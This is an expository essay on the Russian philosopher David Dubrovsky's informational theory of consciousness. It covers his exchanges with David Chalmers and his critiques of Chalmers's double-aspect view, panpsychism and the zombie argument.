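# David Dubrovsky on David Chalmers and the hard problem of consciousness

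## The hard problem and the record of Dubrovsky's exchange with Chalmers

The hard problem of consciousness is the question of why and how processes in the brain come with subjective experience. The Australian philosopher David Chalmers gave it this name at a conference in Tucson, Arizona, in 1994. By then David Dubrovsky, now at the Institute of Philosophy of the Russian Academy of Sciences in Moscow, had worked on consciousness and the brain for more than thirty years. He holds that a conscious state is information carried by a brain process, and he thinks this answers the problem. In 2007 he published a reply to Chalmers in the Russian journal *Voprosy Filosofii* (Problems of Philosophy). The two have also exchanged letters and talked in person, but most of the public record of their contact comes from Moscow.

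### What the easy problems leave out

Chalmers (1995), in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, began by noting that people use the word "conscious" in several ways. They call a mental state conscious when the person can report it, attend to it or use it to control behaviour, and they call a person conscious when they are awake. Chalmers grouped the tasks of explaining these abilities, and the abilities to tell stimuli apart and integrate information, as the easy problems. They are easy only by comparison, and he expected the details to take a century or two. But scientists already know what an answer would look like. Each ability is a function, meaning a causal role in producing behaviour, and one explains a function by finding the mechanism that performs it.

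This method does not seem to explain experience, and Chalmers used the example of the gene to show why. Suppose someone accepts the whole account of how DNA stores and transmits hereditary information, but complains that nobody has explained how DNA is a gene. That person has misunderstood the word "gene", which just means something that does that job. Chalmers saw no such mistake in accepting a complete account of how a brain discriminates, integrates and reports information, and then asking why any of it is experienced. He thought that question was still open after all the functions had been explained.

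When a person looks at something red, light reaches the retina, the visual system distinguishes it from light of other wavelengths, and the person says "red" or stops the car. All of this is function. But the person also sees a vivid red, and there is something it is like to see it. Philosophers call such felt qualities qualia. Nobody can derive the look of red, or even the fact that red has a look, from a description of wavelengths, cells and responses, however detailed. This missing step is called the explanatory gap, a term Chalmers credited to Levine, who introduced it in 1983. Chalmers famously asked why all this information-processing does not go on "in the dark", with no inner feel.

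Chalmers then applied the question to the theories of the day. Francis Crick and Christof Koch had proposed that oscillations of 35 to 75 hertz in the cerebral cortex are the basis of consciousness, partly because they might bind an object's colour and shape together. Chalmers granted that this could explain the binding, but asked why binding should feel like anything. Bernard Baars had proposed that the contents of consciousness are whatever the brain broadcasts to its many specialised processors. Chalmers asked why broadcasting should give rise to experience. One can likewise ask Dubrovsky why "information in a brain code" should give rise to experience.

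In the same paper, Chalmers proposed a "double-aspect" view, on which information has a physical aspect and an experienced one. He offered the link between the two as a basic law of nature, to be added to physics, and did not claim to derive it from anything in the brain.

### Dubrovsky's work

Dubrovsky became interested in the problem in the 1950s, soon after university. In 1962 he defended his candidate's dissertation, roughly a PhD, on the "analytic-synthetic character" of the brain's activity. He later defended a dissertation for the higher Soviet doctorate, *Philosophical Analysis of the Psychophysiological Problem*. *On the Concepts of Mental Causation and Informational Causation* (Dubrovsky, 2025) dates this defence to 1968, while *Mind and Brain* (Dubrovsky, 2024) dates it to 1969. The dates may differ because he had to appear before the dissertation council three times, and a fourth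 time before the national commission that confirmed degrees. He attributes this to supporters of Evald Ilyenkov, an influential Soviet Marxist with whom he had started a public dispute in 1968 about the nature of the ideal. In 1971 the Academy's publishing house, Nauka, published the dissertation as a book, *Mental Phenomena and the Brain*, which runs to 386 pages and cites almost a thousand works.

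The political trouble lasted for years and affected who could read him. In 1976 the authorities did not let him travel to a philosophy congress in Düsseldorf, where he was to be a main speaker on consciousness and the brain. Two years later the Hungarian neurophysiologist János Szentágothai planned a symposium on Dubrovsky's theory and moved the date three times, but Moscow State University, where Dubrovsky then taught, never processed the trip. In 1980 an article in *Kommunist*, the journal of the party's Central Committee, accused him of openly revising the Marxist-Leninist theory of consciousness. Very little of his work reached English readers. *On the Results of Working Out the Main Theoretical Questions of the "Hard Problem of Consciousness"*, a career report he wrote at 92, lists one translated article from 1987 and one book from 1988, and then no article in English until 2019.

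Dubrovsky read the English-language literature closely, mostly to disagree with it. He published his first critique of analytic philosophy of mind, the tradition to which Chalmers belongs, in the journal *Filosofskie Nauki* in 1975. The first part of his 1980 book *Information, Consciousness, Brain*, almost 100 of its 286 pages, criticises attempts to reduce the mental to the physical, and the second part sets out his own theory. He later wrote separate articles on Thomas Nagel, John Searle, Daniel Dennett and Chalmers, and reprinted all four in a book in 2019. In 2025 he said that all four had appeared in *Voprosy Filosofii*. The articles on Nagel (2002, no. 10) and Chalmers (2007, no. 3) did, but his own earlier bibliography lists the Dennett article in a 2003 collection, so the 2025 statement is probably a mistake.

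### Letters, a reply and a lecture

*The Informational Conceptions of Consciousness of D.I. Dubrovsky and D. Chalmers* (Zhudina, 2024) reports that the contact began in 2005, when Dubrovsky sent Chalmers a translation of the article on Nagel to find out what he thought of it. Anastasia Zhudina, then a postgraduate at Moscow State University, is a critic of Dubrovsky's theory, so she had no obvious reason to exaggerate the connection. She adds in a footnote that only Chalmers has kept the correspondence.

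Dubrovsky confirms that he and Chalmers corresponded briefly. He mentions it in a footnote to *Subjective Reality and the Brain*, his response to a 2009 book on the hard problem by the Moscow philosopher Vadim Vasilyev. According to the footnote, his 2007 article "Why Subjective Reality, or 'Why Do Not Information Processes Go in the Dark?'. A Reply to D. Chalmers" (pp. 90–104) answered questions that Chalmers had put to him in their letters. Dubrovsky singles out two that he tried to answer: why evolution produced subjective reality, his term for conscious states as the person experiences them, and why some information processes in the brain do not go on "in the dark", that is, without experience. Chalmers had already raised the second question in print in 1995, and Dubrovsky only paraphrases the letters, so it is hard to tell how much they added.

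There is better evidence that the two men met, though not of what they talked about. In 2025 Dubrovsky recalled that Chalmers had spoken at the university's philosophy faculty at Vasilyev's invitation, and that he too had been able to talk with Chalmers. He gave no date or details. The Moscow Center for Consciousness Studies, which Vasilyev founded, records a lecture that Chalmers gave at the university on 14 June 2016 at the Center's invitation. This is very probably the same visit. The independent record is useful because Dubrovsky's 2025 recollections are imprecise in places. For instance, he writes that Vasilyev's 2009 book contained a detailed critique of his theory, but at the time he had complained that Vasilyev gave it a few lines in an endnote.

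The lecture had the title "The Hard Problem of Consciousness: 300 Years On". More than 600 people came and over 400 followed it online, according to the Moscow Center for Consciousness Studies, in *The lecture of David Chalmers was held at MSU June 14th*, which also notes that Chalmers mentioned Dubrovsky. (The web page bears a date in June 2018, but so does the Center's greeting for Chalmers's fiftieth birthday, which fell in 2016.)

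No published response by Chalmers to the 2007 article is known. The closest is his undated set of slides, *The Hard Problem of Consciousness*, which shares its title with the Moscow lecture. One slide quotes Dubrovsky at some length, from his claim that "every phenomenon of consciousness is a piece of information" to his conclusion that this in principle answers the question of how the mental and the physical are necessarily connected. On the next slide, Chalmers presents his own double-aspect view. Slightly later, he sorts informational theories by their metaphysics and puts Dubrovsky under "type-A materialism", his label for the position that once science has explained the objective functions, nothing about consciousness remains to be explained. His whole comment is "Dubrovsky: there is no explanatory gap."

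Dubrovsky might well object to being grouped with Dennett, Chalmers's main example of a type-A materialist, because he criticises Dennett for denying that the mental exists as anything distinct. But Chalmers's definition also covers people who accept that experience is real and think that explaining the functions explains it. Dubrovsky's own statements about the gap are more careful than the slide suggests. In the response to Vasilyev, he calls it a real break between the concepts for consciousness and those for the brain, and says that a framework uniting them can and must overcome it. He is claiming to have closed the gap rather than denying that it ever existed. Chalmers did not use the label dismissively, and in the same slides he calls the type-A view important and under-developed.

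### Who was first

Dubrovsky complained in 2025 that all his critics stress how close his theory is to Chalmers's, which makes it look unoriginal. The two theories do resemble each other. Zhudina describes an early paper by Chalmers, *Mind, Pattern and Information*, in which a mental event is a pattern in the brain when viewed from outside and information when viewed from within. To show that his work came first, Dubrovsky points out that he defended his first dissertation in 1962, four years before Chalmers was born, and his doctorate when Chalmers was two.

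Dubrovsky's 1971 book is enough by itself to settle the charge of borrowing in his favour. His 1962 dissertation is the weakest evidence, since by his own account it treated only separate aspects of the problem. Dubrovsky does not suggest that Chalmers took anything from him, but he reproaches Chalmers for not citing analytic philosophers who had the idea earlier. He names Arthur Danto, who suggested in 1973 that mental phenomena are information embodied in brain processes resembling systems of signs, and Clifford Hooker, who made a similar suggestion in 1975 but leaned towards a Platonic view of information. As far as Dubrovsky knows, Danto was the first in that tradition to state the idea clearly.

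Dubrovsky is equally unimpressed by two principles that Chalmers used in his theory. Leonov (2017) summarizes both in *Facing Up to David Chalmers' Philosophy of Mind*. "Structural coherence" means that the structure of experience matches the structure of the information a person can use and report, and "organizational invariance" means that systems with the same functional organization have the same experiences. Dubrovsky traces coherence to the Gestalt psychologists of the 1930s and invariance to Alan Turing.

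Dubrovsky also makes the broader charge that the hard problem was new only in name. Ivan Pavlov, he says, had already asked how the matter of the brain produces a subjective phenomenon, and Soviet philosophers discussed the question in detail in the 1960s and 1970s. Chalmers would hardly deny that he had predecessors. In the slides he goes back past Leibniz to Galen and to an Indian materialist of about 600 BC, and he quotes the same remark by Pavlov, from 1923. The longer version of the quotation weakens Dubrovsky's use of it. Pavlov mentions the question of how the brain creates subjective phenomena in order to say that he will not touch on it, and then turns to what is an easy problem in Chalmers's terms, the nervous processes that go on when people say they are conscious.

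Chalmers claims modest novelties for himself as of 1994: a catchy name, a distinction between problems, and labels that "encapsulate an argument". He argues that purely physical explanations explain only objective functions, and that explaining consciousness takes more than that, so no purely physical explanation can explain consciousness. His substantive disagreement with Dubrovsky is over this argument, and the dates have no bearing on it.

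Dubrovsky finds the distinction between easy and hard problems loose and not very productive. In his view, the easy problems cover only the outward signs of consciousness and leave out subjective reality, but any proper study of behavioural control or verbal report will have to ask what subjective reality contributes to them. Chalmers had allowed for this in his 1995 paper, where he wrote that experience may turn out to have an important function, but that explaining the experience would still involve more than explaining the function. Dubrovsky has to show either that explaining the function is enough or that his theory explains the rest.

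Dubrovsky and Chalmers may also mean different things by the hard problem. Dubrovsky (2019), in *"The Hard Problem of Consciousness". Theoretical Solution of Its Main Questions*, defines it as the problem of explaining the connection between subjective reality and brain processes. In his response to Vasilyev, he divides it into two main questions: how conscious states, which have no mass, energy or position in space, are connected with the brain, and how they can act on the body. For Chalmers, the hard problem is why the brain's information is experienced at all. Dubrovsky lists that question later, among those he expects to be able to answer once he has dealt with the two main ones.

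## Experience as information carried by a brain code

Dubrovsky answers the first of his two main questions by comparing conscious states to messages. A weather forecast, like a conscious state, has no mass. The sheet of paper it is printed on has mass, and so does the air that carries a speaker's voice, but nobody finds it mysterious that paper or air can carry a forecast. Dubrovsky thinks a brain process carries a conscious state in the same way.

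### The three starting points

By information Dubrovsky means the content of a message or signal, a usage he takes from Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics. Russian philosophers disagree about how widely information occurs. On the "attributive" view every material system has it, and on the "functional" view only self-organising systems do, such as organisms and societies. Dubrovsky prefers the functional view but says that his theory works with either. He then asks the reader to accept three things:

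1. Information always has a physical carrier and does not exist apart from one.
2. Information is invariant to the physical properties of its carrier. People can pass on the forecast that it will rain tomorrow in speech, in writing, in Morse code or in another language, and these carriers differ in mass, energy and extent.
3. One may treat a conscious state, such as the sight of an object at a given moment, as information about that object.

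Dubrovsky qualifies the invariance principle by saying that the information stays the same only for a given organism, person or community. For example, dots and dashes convey a rain forecast only to someone who knows Morse code.

Dubrovsky regards the first two points as principles that no observation has refuted. He calls the third an agreement, which he finds intuitively acceptable and well supported by ordinary and scientific experience. He reasons that information has a meaning and a use as well as a form. One can ask what a signal is about and what it leads its receiver to do, and the same questions apply to a perception or a wish. In his 2015 book, Dubrovsky complained that critics had never examined how his conclusions follow from these premises.

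Suppose a person sees an object. Dubrovsky calls the percept A. If A is information, and information always has a carrier, then A has a carrier, which he calls X. According to neuroscience, X is a pattern of activity across many nerve cells, which Dubrovsky calls a "neurodynamic system".

According to Dubrovsky, A and X occur at the same time and have the same cause, which in perception is the person's contact with the object. X is the code of A, not its cause, and the two correspond one to one. Similarly, the ink of the written word "rain" does not first appear on the page and then produce the meaning.

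Dubrovsky calls this relation code dependence. Its main feature is that the link between a piece of information and its carrier arises historically, in the evolution of a species or the life of an individual, and could have arisen differently. His examples include the variety of human languages and the genetic code. In his response to Vasilyev, Dubrovsky quotes Francis Crick, one of the discoverers of the genetic code, who thought that its pairings with particular amino acids were largely a historical accident. Once a link exists, though, the organism relies on it. The link may last for a single action, for as long as a conditioned reflex, for a lifetime or, with DNA, for as long as there has been life on Earth. A code need not resemble what it stands for. The experience of red, for example, corresponds strictly to its usual cause but need not be like it.

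He concludes that physics cannot explain what X does, even though X consists of physical parts. Similarly, no one could learn what a sentence means from a complete chemical analysis of the page it is written on.

### Natural and alien codes

If information exists only in code, nobody can observe it without a code, so decoding can only mean converting a code that a system cannot use into one that it can. Dubrovsky calls a code "natural" if the system can use it as it stands, and "alien" if the system has to convert it first. A friend's smile is a natural code, because a person sees it as a smile rather than as a set of facial movements. The brain's trains of impulses to the hand are also a natural code, because the muscles respond to them directly. An unknown language is an alien code. Most alien codes come from outside, but Dubrovsky thinks that some arise within a person, such as distressing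 feelings from the unconscious or the body that the person cannot interpret.

The brain code X is peculiar because it is both natural and alien. It gives the person the experience A directly, without translation. But the person doesn't know where X is in the brain or what it consists of, and in that respect it is like an unknown script. In a 2018 article on subjective reality, Dubrovsky writes that when he sees a tree, he knows about the tree and knows that he is seeing it, but he doesn't feel what is happening in his head. He calls this having information in "pure" form. The phrase can mislead, because the information still has a carrier, which the person isn't aware of.

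Dubrovsky uses the invariance principle to explain why people are unaware of their brains. Since different carriers can hold the same information, an animal gained nothing by keeping track of the carrier. It needed to know about a predator, not the cells that registered it, so evolution never produced the ability to track those cells. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why people are aware of things like trees.

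Deciphering X would mean learning the code from outside. Dubrovsky distinguishes a "direct" task, in which one has the code and looks for its content, from a "reverse" task, in which one has the content and looks for the code. Research on consciousness mostly involves the reverse task, because the investigator starts from the experience. He expects this to be harder, since more than one carrier could hold the same content. If it succeeded, researchers could record X and convert it into a text or picture, which their own brains would read as a natural code and other people could check. Dubrovsky is uneasy about this prospect because he thinks society depends on people's minds being relatively closed to one another. He asks what would happen to politics and the economy if everyone, or only some people, suddenly became "open".

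### The white square

Experience is continuous, so researchers have to isolate a piece of it with definite boundaries before looking for its carrier. Dubrovsky's example uses a tachistoscope, a device that shows pictures for a fraction of a second. A person in a dark room sees a white square on a black background for the shortest possible time. Dubrovsky calls the resulting experience a quantum of visual perception. Since the experience (A) and its carrier (X) are simultaneous, researchers can confine their search for X to the same brief interval.

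The researchers then repeat the flash. The features shared by all of one person's percepts of the square are a "personal invariant" of A, and Dubrovsky assumes that X has a matching invariant in that person's brain. With more participants, researchers could look for invariants that hold between people. In the last and most ambitious step, he hopes to find what conscious states of every kind have in common, and so what the brain does whenever a person is conscious.

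Dubrovsky describes an experimental design here but reports no results. He complains that existing studies define the experience they investigate poorly, and he lists six features that a model of X should account for. Even seeing a white square has a time, a content and a type, visual perception. The person also accepts the experience as real or doubts it, cares about it more or less, and has it while doing something. Any model must also include memory and the distinction between self and not-self. This is sensible advice for an experimenter, but the experiment takes for granted that the person sees the square. It could show which brain activity accompanies seeing the square, but not why that activity is accompanied by any experience.

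### Nagel's bridge

Dubrovsky claims that his approach closes the explanatory gap, and he takes his standard for closing it from Thomas Nagel. In *Conceiving the Impossible and the Mind-Body Problem*, Nagel (1998) discussed the strong impression that a working body and a conscious mind are linked only contingently, so that one could have existed without the other. He thought this impression must be an illusion, but he did not want to remove it in the usual reductionist way, by analysing mental concepts until they fit the physical ones.

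Nagel's article came out in Russian in 2001, and Dubrovsky replied to it in a 2002 article. According to Dubrovsky, Nagel held that nobody had a plausible answer to the mind-body problem and that work on it had reached an impasse. Dubrovsky still thinks Nagel was right to try to build a "conceptual bridge" between the terms for consciousness and those for the brain. Dubrovsky thinks the concept of information is that bridge.

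In his response to Vasilyev, Dubrovsky argues that information can be described both in the terms people use for conscious states (meaning, value, purpose and will) and in the terms they use for brain processes (mass, energy and position). One can say what a message means and what it is for, and because it must have a carrier, one can also give the carrier's physical and chemical properties. He concludes that the two descriptions belong to a single account of one informational process.

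This joins two vocabularies, but perhaps not the two that Chalmers had in mind. Dubrovsky's list for the mental side includes meaning, value, purpose and will, but not the look of red. A novel can be described both as paper and ink and as something with meaning and value, without supposing that it feels anything. Dubrovsky's account therefore links matter to meaning, while Chalmers was asking for a link between matter and feeling. Zhudina finds the same shift in Dubrovsky's treatment of qualia. He describes red and pain by their usual causes and by what they cause a person to do, which in her view turns them into signals for action.

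Dubrovsky and Nagel also mean different things by a necessary link. Dubrovsky calls the link between A and X necessary because information cannot exist without a carrier, so there can be no experience without something to carry it. The hard problem is the converse question of why this brain activity could not occur without the experience. A one-to-one correspondence would mean that X never occurs without A, but it does not follow from the three starting points, and Dubrovsky simply adds it. Code dependence even counts against it. If the pairing of A with X is a historical accident, like the pairings in the genetic code, then X might have carried something else, and nothing in X itself guarantees A. Nagel wanted to show that the contingency was an illusion, whereas Dubrovsky's theory includes some of it.

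### Is it enough to call experience information?

The argument depends mostly on the third starting point, that a conscious state is information. By itself, this does not distinguish conscious states from unconscious ones. Dubrovsky wrote in 2024 that the informational level of life includes consciousness, the unconscious mind, and processes below the mind, such as genetic regulation. His example is the body's unconscious management of roughly 100,000 kilometres of blood vessels. On his account, these processes also have contents, carriers and codes. Similarly, if the white square is flashed slightly too briefly, the person may see nothing while their visual system still registers information about the square.

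Something else must therefore distinguish the information that people experience. Dubrovsky says that the person has it in "pure" form and can work with it at will. "Pure" form could mean only that the system has no information about the carrier, but this is also true of a spinal reflex or a pocket calculator. It could also mean that the content is present to someone who is aware of it, which identifies conscious states only by restating that they are conscious. Working with information at will is a function, and Chalmers asked why functions come with experience. Dubrovsky also proposes that the brain recodes information a second time for the self, and his explanation of experience has to rest on this mechanism, not on his starting points.

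Dubrovsky offers the third point as an agreement and uses it first of all to explain the connection between mind and brain, so it would be unfair to expect more of it. It helps there by letting a materialist accept that thoughts have no weight without making them supernatural. But the comparison with messages is limited. A forecast has no position because it is something general that any number of sheets of paper can share, whereas the sight of the square is a single event that happens to one person at one moment.

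Abramov (2017), a friendlier critic, saw a similar limit as a strength. His review of Dubrovsky's 2015 book, *Strong and Problematic Aspects of the Information Concept of Consciousness*, noted that the book treats being information as only one aspect of consciousness, alongside features such as truth, value and will. He concluded that the theory does not reduce consciousness to anything else. If he is right, however, an account of how the brain carries information covers only one aspect of consciousness. Zhudina concludes that Dubrovsky leaves open why information is experienced and not merely represented.

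### What brain decoding shows

Dubrovsky sees brain decoding as the first success of the research programme he has in mind. In 2019 he cited two studies that used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. In 2008 Miyawaki and colleagues reconstructed simple black-and-white still images from the brain activity of people looking at them, by combining decoders for small parts of the picture at several scales. In 2011 Nishimoto and colleagues did something similar with colour film clips. Dubrovsky called such results only a first step, because fMRI reflects the neural code very indirectly.

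To build a decoder of this kind, researchers record a person's brain activity while the person looks at pictures known to the researchers, and they fit a statistical model that links the two. Then they apply the model to new recordings. If it works, brain activity varies systematically with what the person sees, and the scanner picks up enough of the variation to recover a picture. One would expect this if percepts have carriers in the brain.

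Dubrovsky's opponents would also expect this. Chalmers predicts the same correlations from his principle of structural coherence, and a dualist who believed in regular laws linking mind and brain would predict them too. An engineer can reconstruct a scene from a camera's electrical signals without concluding that the camera sees it. Unlike the camera, the person in the scanner says they see something, and that report, not the decoded picture, is the evidence for their experience.

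Abramov doubted that brain reading would ever recover every particular thought in a person's mind. Whether he was right makes little difference to the hard problem. Even if a perfect decoder matched every brain state to a thought, one could still ask why those brain states feel like anything.

### One code, many carriers

A dictionary needs stable pairs of A and X, but Dubrovsky seems to make conflicting claims about how they pair. His invariance principle allows the same A to have many carriers, while his claim of one-to-one correspondence means that each A has exactly one X. These claims contradict each other unless they are restricted in some way.

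They are compatible if the correspondence holds only within one person's code at one time. One person's code, C, can pair every percept with exactly one brain process, so that C(A) = X, while another person's code, D, gives D(A) = Y. Similarly, each letter has one sign in Morse and a different one in Braille. Dubrovsky's wording allows for this, since he ties invariance to a "given" system and adds that the brain's make-up limits the range of possible carriers.

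Zhudina thinks that such a close match commits Dubrovsky to the identity theory, the view that mental states are brain states. In his 1971 book, he wrote that a conscious state can be regarded as isomorphic to its brain process, meaning that the two share a structure. He rejects identity because the brain contains no copy of the image the person experiences. She replies that a conscious state could be identical with a brain state without such a copy. This seems right for a single experience in a single person. But Dubrovsky could not say that seeing a white square is the same type of brain process in everyone, because under the invariance principle the carriers can differ.

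This is a problem for the white-square experiment. If each person's code is partly the product of their own history, researchers may find little in common between one brain and the next. Dubrovsky believes that the carriers share enough general features to be deciphered, and he points out that scientists always have to find unity in diversity. That is a reasonable working assumption, but only experiments can show whether it holds.

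Dubrovsky also infers from invariance that subjective reality could exist on a non-biological substrate. He considers it a functional property of a self-organising system, and he sees no theoretical bar to building such a system from other elements, so long as it could present information in "pure" form to its own control centre and operate on it. He credits Turing with the underlying idea that systems with different physical properties can reproduce the same set of functions, and he finds it restated in Chalmers's principle of organizational invariance. But Chalmers's principle is about experiences, so it follows from Turing's idea only if one assumes that experience depends on function alone. Malofeykin (2025), in *Current Discussions About the "Consciousness – Brain" Problem*, finds Dubrovsky's approach promising but does not make that assumption about machines. He holds that the builders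 of intelligent systems reproduce mechanisms of natural thinking and not the qualities of consciousness itself.

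## Why information processing does not go on "in the dark"

Chalmers and Dubrovsky both connect experience with information, and both have to deal with the fact that most information processing seems to involve no experience. Chalmers appeals to his proposed law of nature, while Dubrovsky looks for the explanation in what experience does for an animal.

### Chalmers's information spaces

According to Zhudina, Chalmers took his concept of information from Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948. Shannon's concept measures information by how many states something could have been in, regardless of what those states mean. A switch with two equally likely positions carries one bit, and something with n equally likely states carries log₂ n bits. Dubrovsky, by contrast, uses "information" to mean the content of a message.

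Chalmers calls a set of such states, together with their similarities and differences, an information space. The space is an abstraction, but brains and experiences can both have its structure. For example, people can arrange the colours they see along three dimensions, such as hue, saturation and brightness, and the brain's processing of colour also varies in three dimensions. On Chalmers's double-aspect view, the same information space is present in both brain activity and experience.

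Zhudina finds that Chalmers identified qualia with information in papers from his student years. By *The Conscious Mind* (1996), his main book on the subject, he thought that information also had a physical side, so he no longer equated it with experience. Information's physical carrier matters to Chalmers only so far as it supports the right organisation, whereas Dubrovsky insists that nobody can study the pattern apart from the brain that carries it.

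A law linking the two sides would specify when experience occurs, but wouldn't explain why there is any. To address this, Chalmers drew on Bertrand Russell's *The Analysis of Matter* (1927). Physics describes things by their relations to other things, not by what they are like in themselves. An electron's charge, for example, is a matter of how the electron attracts and repels other particles. Russell suggested that matter also has inner properties, and that these might be mental. In that case, experience is part of what physical things are in themselves, rather than something extra that brains produce. Dubrovsky reports that Vasilyev takes this to be Chalmers's answer to the hard problem: brain processes come with experience because the brain's physical reality rests on it.

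### Panpsychism and dualism

Dubrovsky calls this solution illusory. He agrees with Vasilyev that Chalmers is moving towards panpsychism, the view that mind is a basic feature of all matter, because Chalmers allows physical things to have "protophenomenal" properties from which experience could arise. Dubrovsky also objects to the name Chalmers gives his position, "naturalistic dualism". In his view, anyone who makes consciousness as fundamental as the physical world ends up close to Descartes, and calling the position "naturalistic" does not change that.

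Chalmers takes panpsychism seriously, but he did not commit to it in the 1995 paper. He left open whether all information has an experienced side, in which case even a thermostat has some extremely simple experience, or only some information does, in which case the theory needs a further condition to determine which. He admitted that the first possibility was counterintuitive but thought it had a certain elegance. He called his principle extremely speculative and "more of an idea than a theory". Dubrovsky is right about which way Chalmers was leaning, but he treats an open question as an inconsistency.

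The charge of dualism is correct, since Chalmers uses the word himself, but the comparison with Descartes is misleading, because Descartes believed that minds could exist without bodies, while Chalmers adds only new properties and the laws that tie them to physical ones. Dubrovsky's complaint that Chalmers wavers over whether experience affects anything is stronger. In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers writes that his position implies at least a weak form of epiphenomenalism, the view that experience has no effects, but that the question remains open. Alexander Gusev, a philosopher at Dubrovsky's institute, quotes this passage in *Zombies*, a 2024 collection of essays by Anokhin, Besedin, Bechin and colleagues.

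Gusev also mentions the "combination problem", which Dubrovsky does not raise in his response to Vasilyev. If the smallest parts of the brain have some faint experience, someone has to explain how billions of these experiences combine into one person's experience of looking at a tree. Gusev expects anyone who follows Russell here to be stuck on this problem for a long time.

Dubrovsky avoids the problem with a further condition of the kind Chalmers left open. He holds that information becomes experience only when a brain recodes it in a particular way, which only some animals' brains do.

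### Why moving animals need a mind

Dubrovsky set out his answer in the 2007 reply. His 2019 article gives a shorter version and refers readers to the reply for details. The shorter version begins with the first multicellular organisms. Their cells had to act together, although they already had fairly rigid programmes of their own, which had evolved over hundreds of millions of years. Too much central control would have disrupted these programmes, and too little would have let the organism fall apart. Control also had to be fast.

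According to Dubrovsky, evolution solved this problem with mental control, but only in organisms that moved actively. Plants stay in one place and never developed minds. A moving animal keeps meeting new situations, and its nervous system has to combine signals from its body and its surroundings before it acts. Sensations with an emotional tone developed first, followed by perceptions and concepts. The internal organs could keep running automatically, without experience. Dubrovsky therefore believes that animals have subjective reality, and that the more complex ones have a kind of self.

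Dubrovsky describes subjective reality as the original form of virtual reality. An animal can try out an action inwardly before moving, put it off, or prepare for something that may never happen. Language later gave humans another level of coding, which improved their ability to think about their own thoughts.

This is a plausible account of why animals need flexible central control. It is less clear that the need for speed favours experience, since people pull their hands away from a hot stove before they feel the pain. Vasilyev makes a more general objection in the endnote to his 2009 book. Whatever function someone gives to qualia, one can always say that the brain could have performed it without them, so the explanation is circular. An animal that ran the same inward trials without feeling anything would have left just as many offspring.

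Dubrovsky replies that this reasoning would make information superfluous as well. If information always exists in a code, one could say that the code produces all the effects and ask what the information is for. But Chalmers's example of the gene shows that the two cases differ, because DNA that performs its function already carries hereditary information. People do seem able to describe a brain that does everything it actually does but feels nothing, and Dubrovsky needs to show that they are mistaken.

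### Information about information

According to Dubrovsky, information becomes experience when the brain recodes it in two steps. After the first step the information is still "in the dark". The second turns it into a natural code of a higher order, which makes it available to the "Ego-system", the part of the brain's organisation that represents the self. He takes the idea of such a system from neuroscientists, including Antonio Damasio and the Russian physiologist D. P. Matyushkin. The recoding produces what Dubrovsky calls "information about information". A person who sees a tree has information about the tree and also the information that the perception is their own. Presumably, information about a white square shown too briefly to be seen goes through the first step but not the second.

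Dubrovsky holds that the brain's information is experienced and not just represented because experience combines representation with control, which allows the self to work with information easily, quickly and at will. He leaves the mechanism for neuroscience to find, but suggests a candidate. The Russian physiologist A. M. Ivanitsky held that a sensation arises in the sensory cortex when incoming signals about a stimulus meet information from memory about what the stimulus means for the person. The information from memory returns to the sensory cortex from areas that deal with memory and motivation.

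Researchers can test such a proposal, for example by checking whether the returning signals are missing when people fail to notice a stimulus. Chalmers's principle gives them nothing so definite to test. But the test would show only which information people experience. Computers also keep information about information. An operating system records who owns each file and who may change it, and these records affect what programs do, yet hardly anyone thinks the computer experiences its files. Dubrovsky could answer that a computer has no Ego-system. But the Ego-system is made up of codes too, so when it receives information, more processing follows, and one can ask why that processing doesn't also go on in the dark. Chalmers asked Baars the same question about broadcasting.

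Dubrovsky could use the recoding to complete a law like Chalmers's. Under this law, information would have an experienced side whenever a brain recodes it for a self. The theory would be reasonable, and it would not imply that thermostats have experience. But the link between recoding and experience would be a basic fact of the theory, and Dubrovsky claims to have explained that link.

### The zombie argument

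The usual way to press this objection is to imagine a zombie, a being physically identical to a person but without experience. The British philosopher Robert Kirk seems to have been the first to use the word in this sense, in 1974. He recalled that it came from a first-year student who interrupted a class on behaviourism to ask whether zombies didn't really exist. Kirk later gave up the argument, and Chalmers is now its main defender. Gusev sets out its simplest form:

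1. Zombies are conceivable.
2. If zombies are conceivable, they are metaphysically possible.
3. If zombies are metaphysically possible, physicalism is false.
4. Therefore, physicalism is false.

The first premise is that a perfect reasoner would find no contradiction in the idea of a zombie, whether or not anyone can picture one. In the second premise, "metaphysically possible" means that zombies exist in some possible world, even if the laws of nature rule them out in this one. The third premise follows from the definition of physicalism. If the physical facts determine all the other facts, two worlds that are physically alike must also be alike in experience, and a world of zombies would be a counterexample.

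Dubrovsky rejects the first premise. In the 2007 reply, which Zhudina quotes, he says that a being with all the functional abilities of a human would have to be conscious, because consciousness integrates the functions that keep an organism whole and alive. He thinks Chalmers relies on a dubious belief that every human activity, including speech and creative work, could go on "in the dark", without consciousness. In his response to Vasilyev, he adds that defenders of zombies are wrong not to count mental functions as functions. He also complains that they argue from isolated examples and never clarify what "all functions" covers.

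The neuroscientist Konstantin Anokhin has a similar worry. In his essay for *Zombies*, he says he can easily picture a zombie walking and talking, but only because he cannot keep every aspect of human behaviour in mind at once. He compares zombies to the magical doubles in a novel by the Strugatsky brothers, which do boring work for their originals but keep giving themselves away.

Chalmers's zombie would behave just like a person, because he stipulates that it is a physical duplicate of one and so has all the person's functions, whatever they turn out to be. Zhudina points out that Chalmers explicitly grants his zombie twin consciousness in the "psychological" sense, which includes attention, self-control and the ability to report on its own states. If Dubrovsky is right about the brain, the zombie would also recode information in two steps and make it available to an Ego-system, and would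 lack only experience. Dubrovsky's objection therefore assumes what he needs to prove, that nothing could have all these functions without experience.

Dubrovsky's own short essay in *Zombies* is less convincing than the 2007 objection. He describes a zombie as a being like himself but artificial, and says he cannot conceive of one because existing models of thought are too limited. But the collection's glossary defines a zombie as physically identical to a human, so the limits of computer modelling are irrelevant. He also says that an artificial intelligence with subjective reality is unlikely but theoretically conceivable, which is a separate question. His favourite objection is that people who believe in zombies should explain how they themselves could be zombies, given what they know of their own experience. Chalmers agrees that he is not a zombie, so this objection does not count against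 him. It is a fair challenge to another contributor, Artem Besedin, who defends the "illusionist" view that phenomenal consciousness does not exist and that people are zombies.

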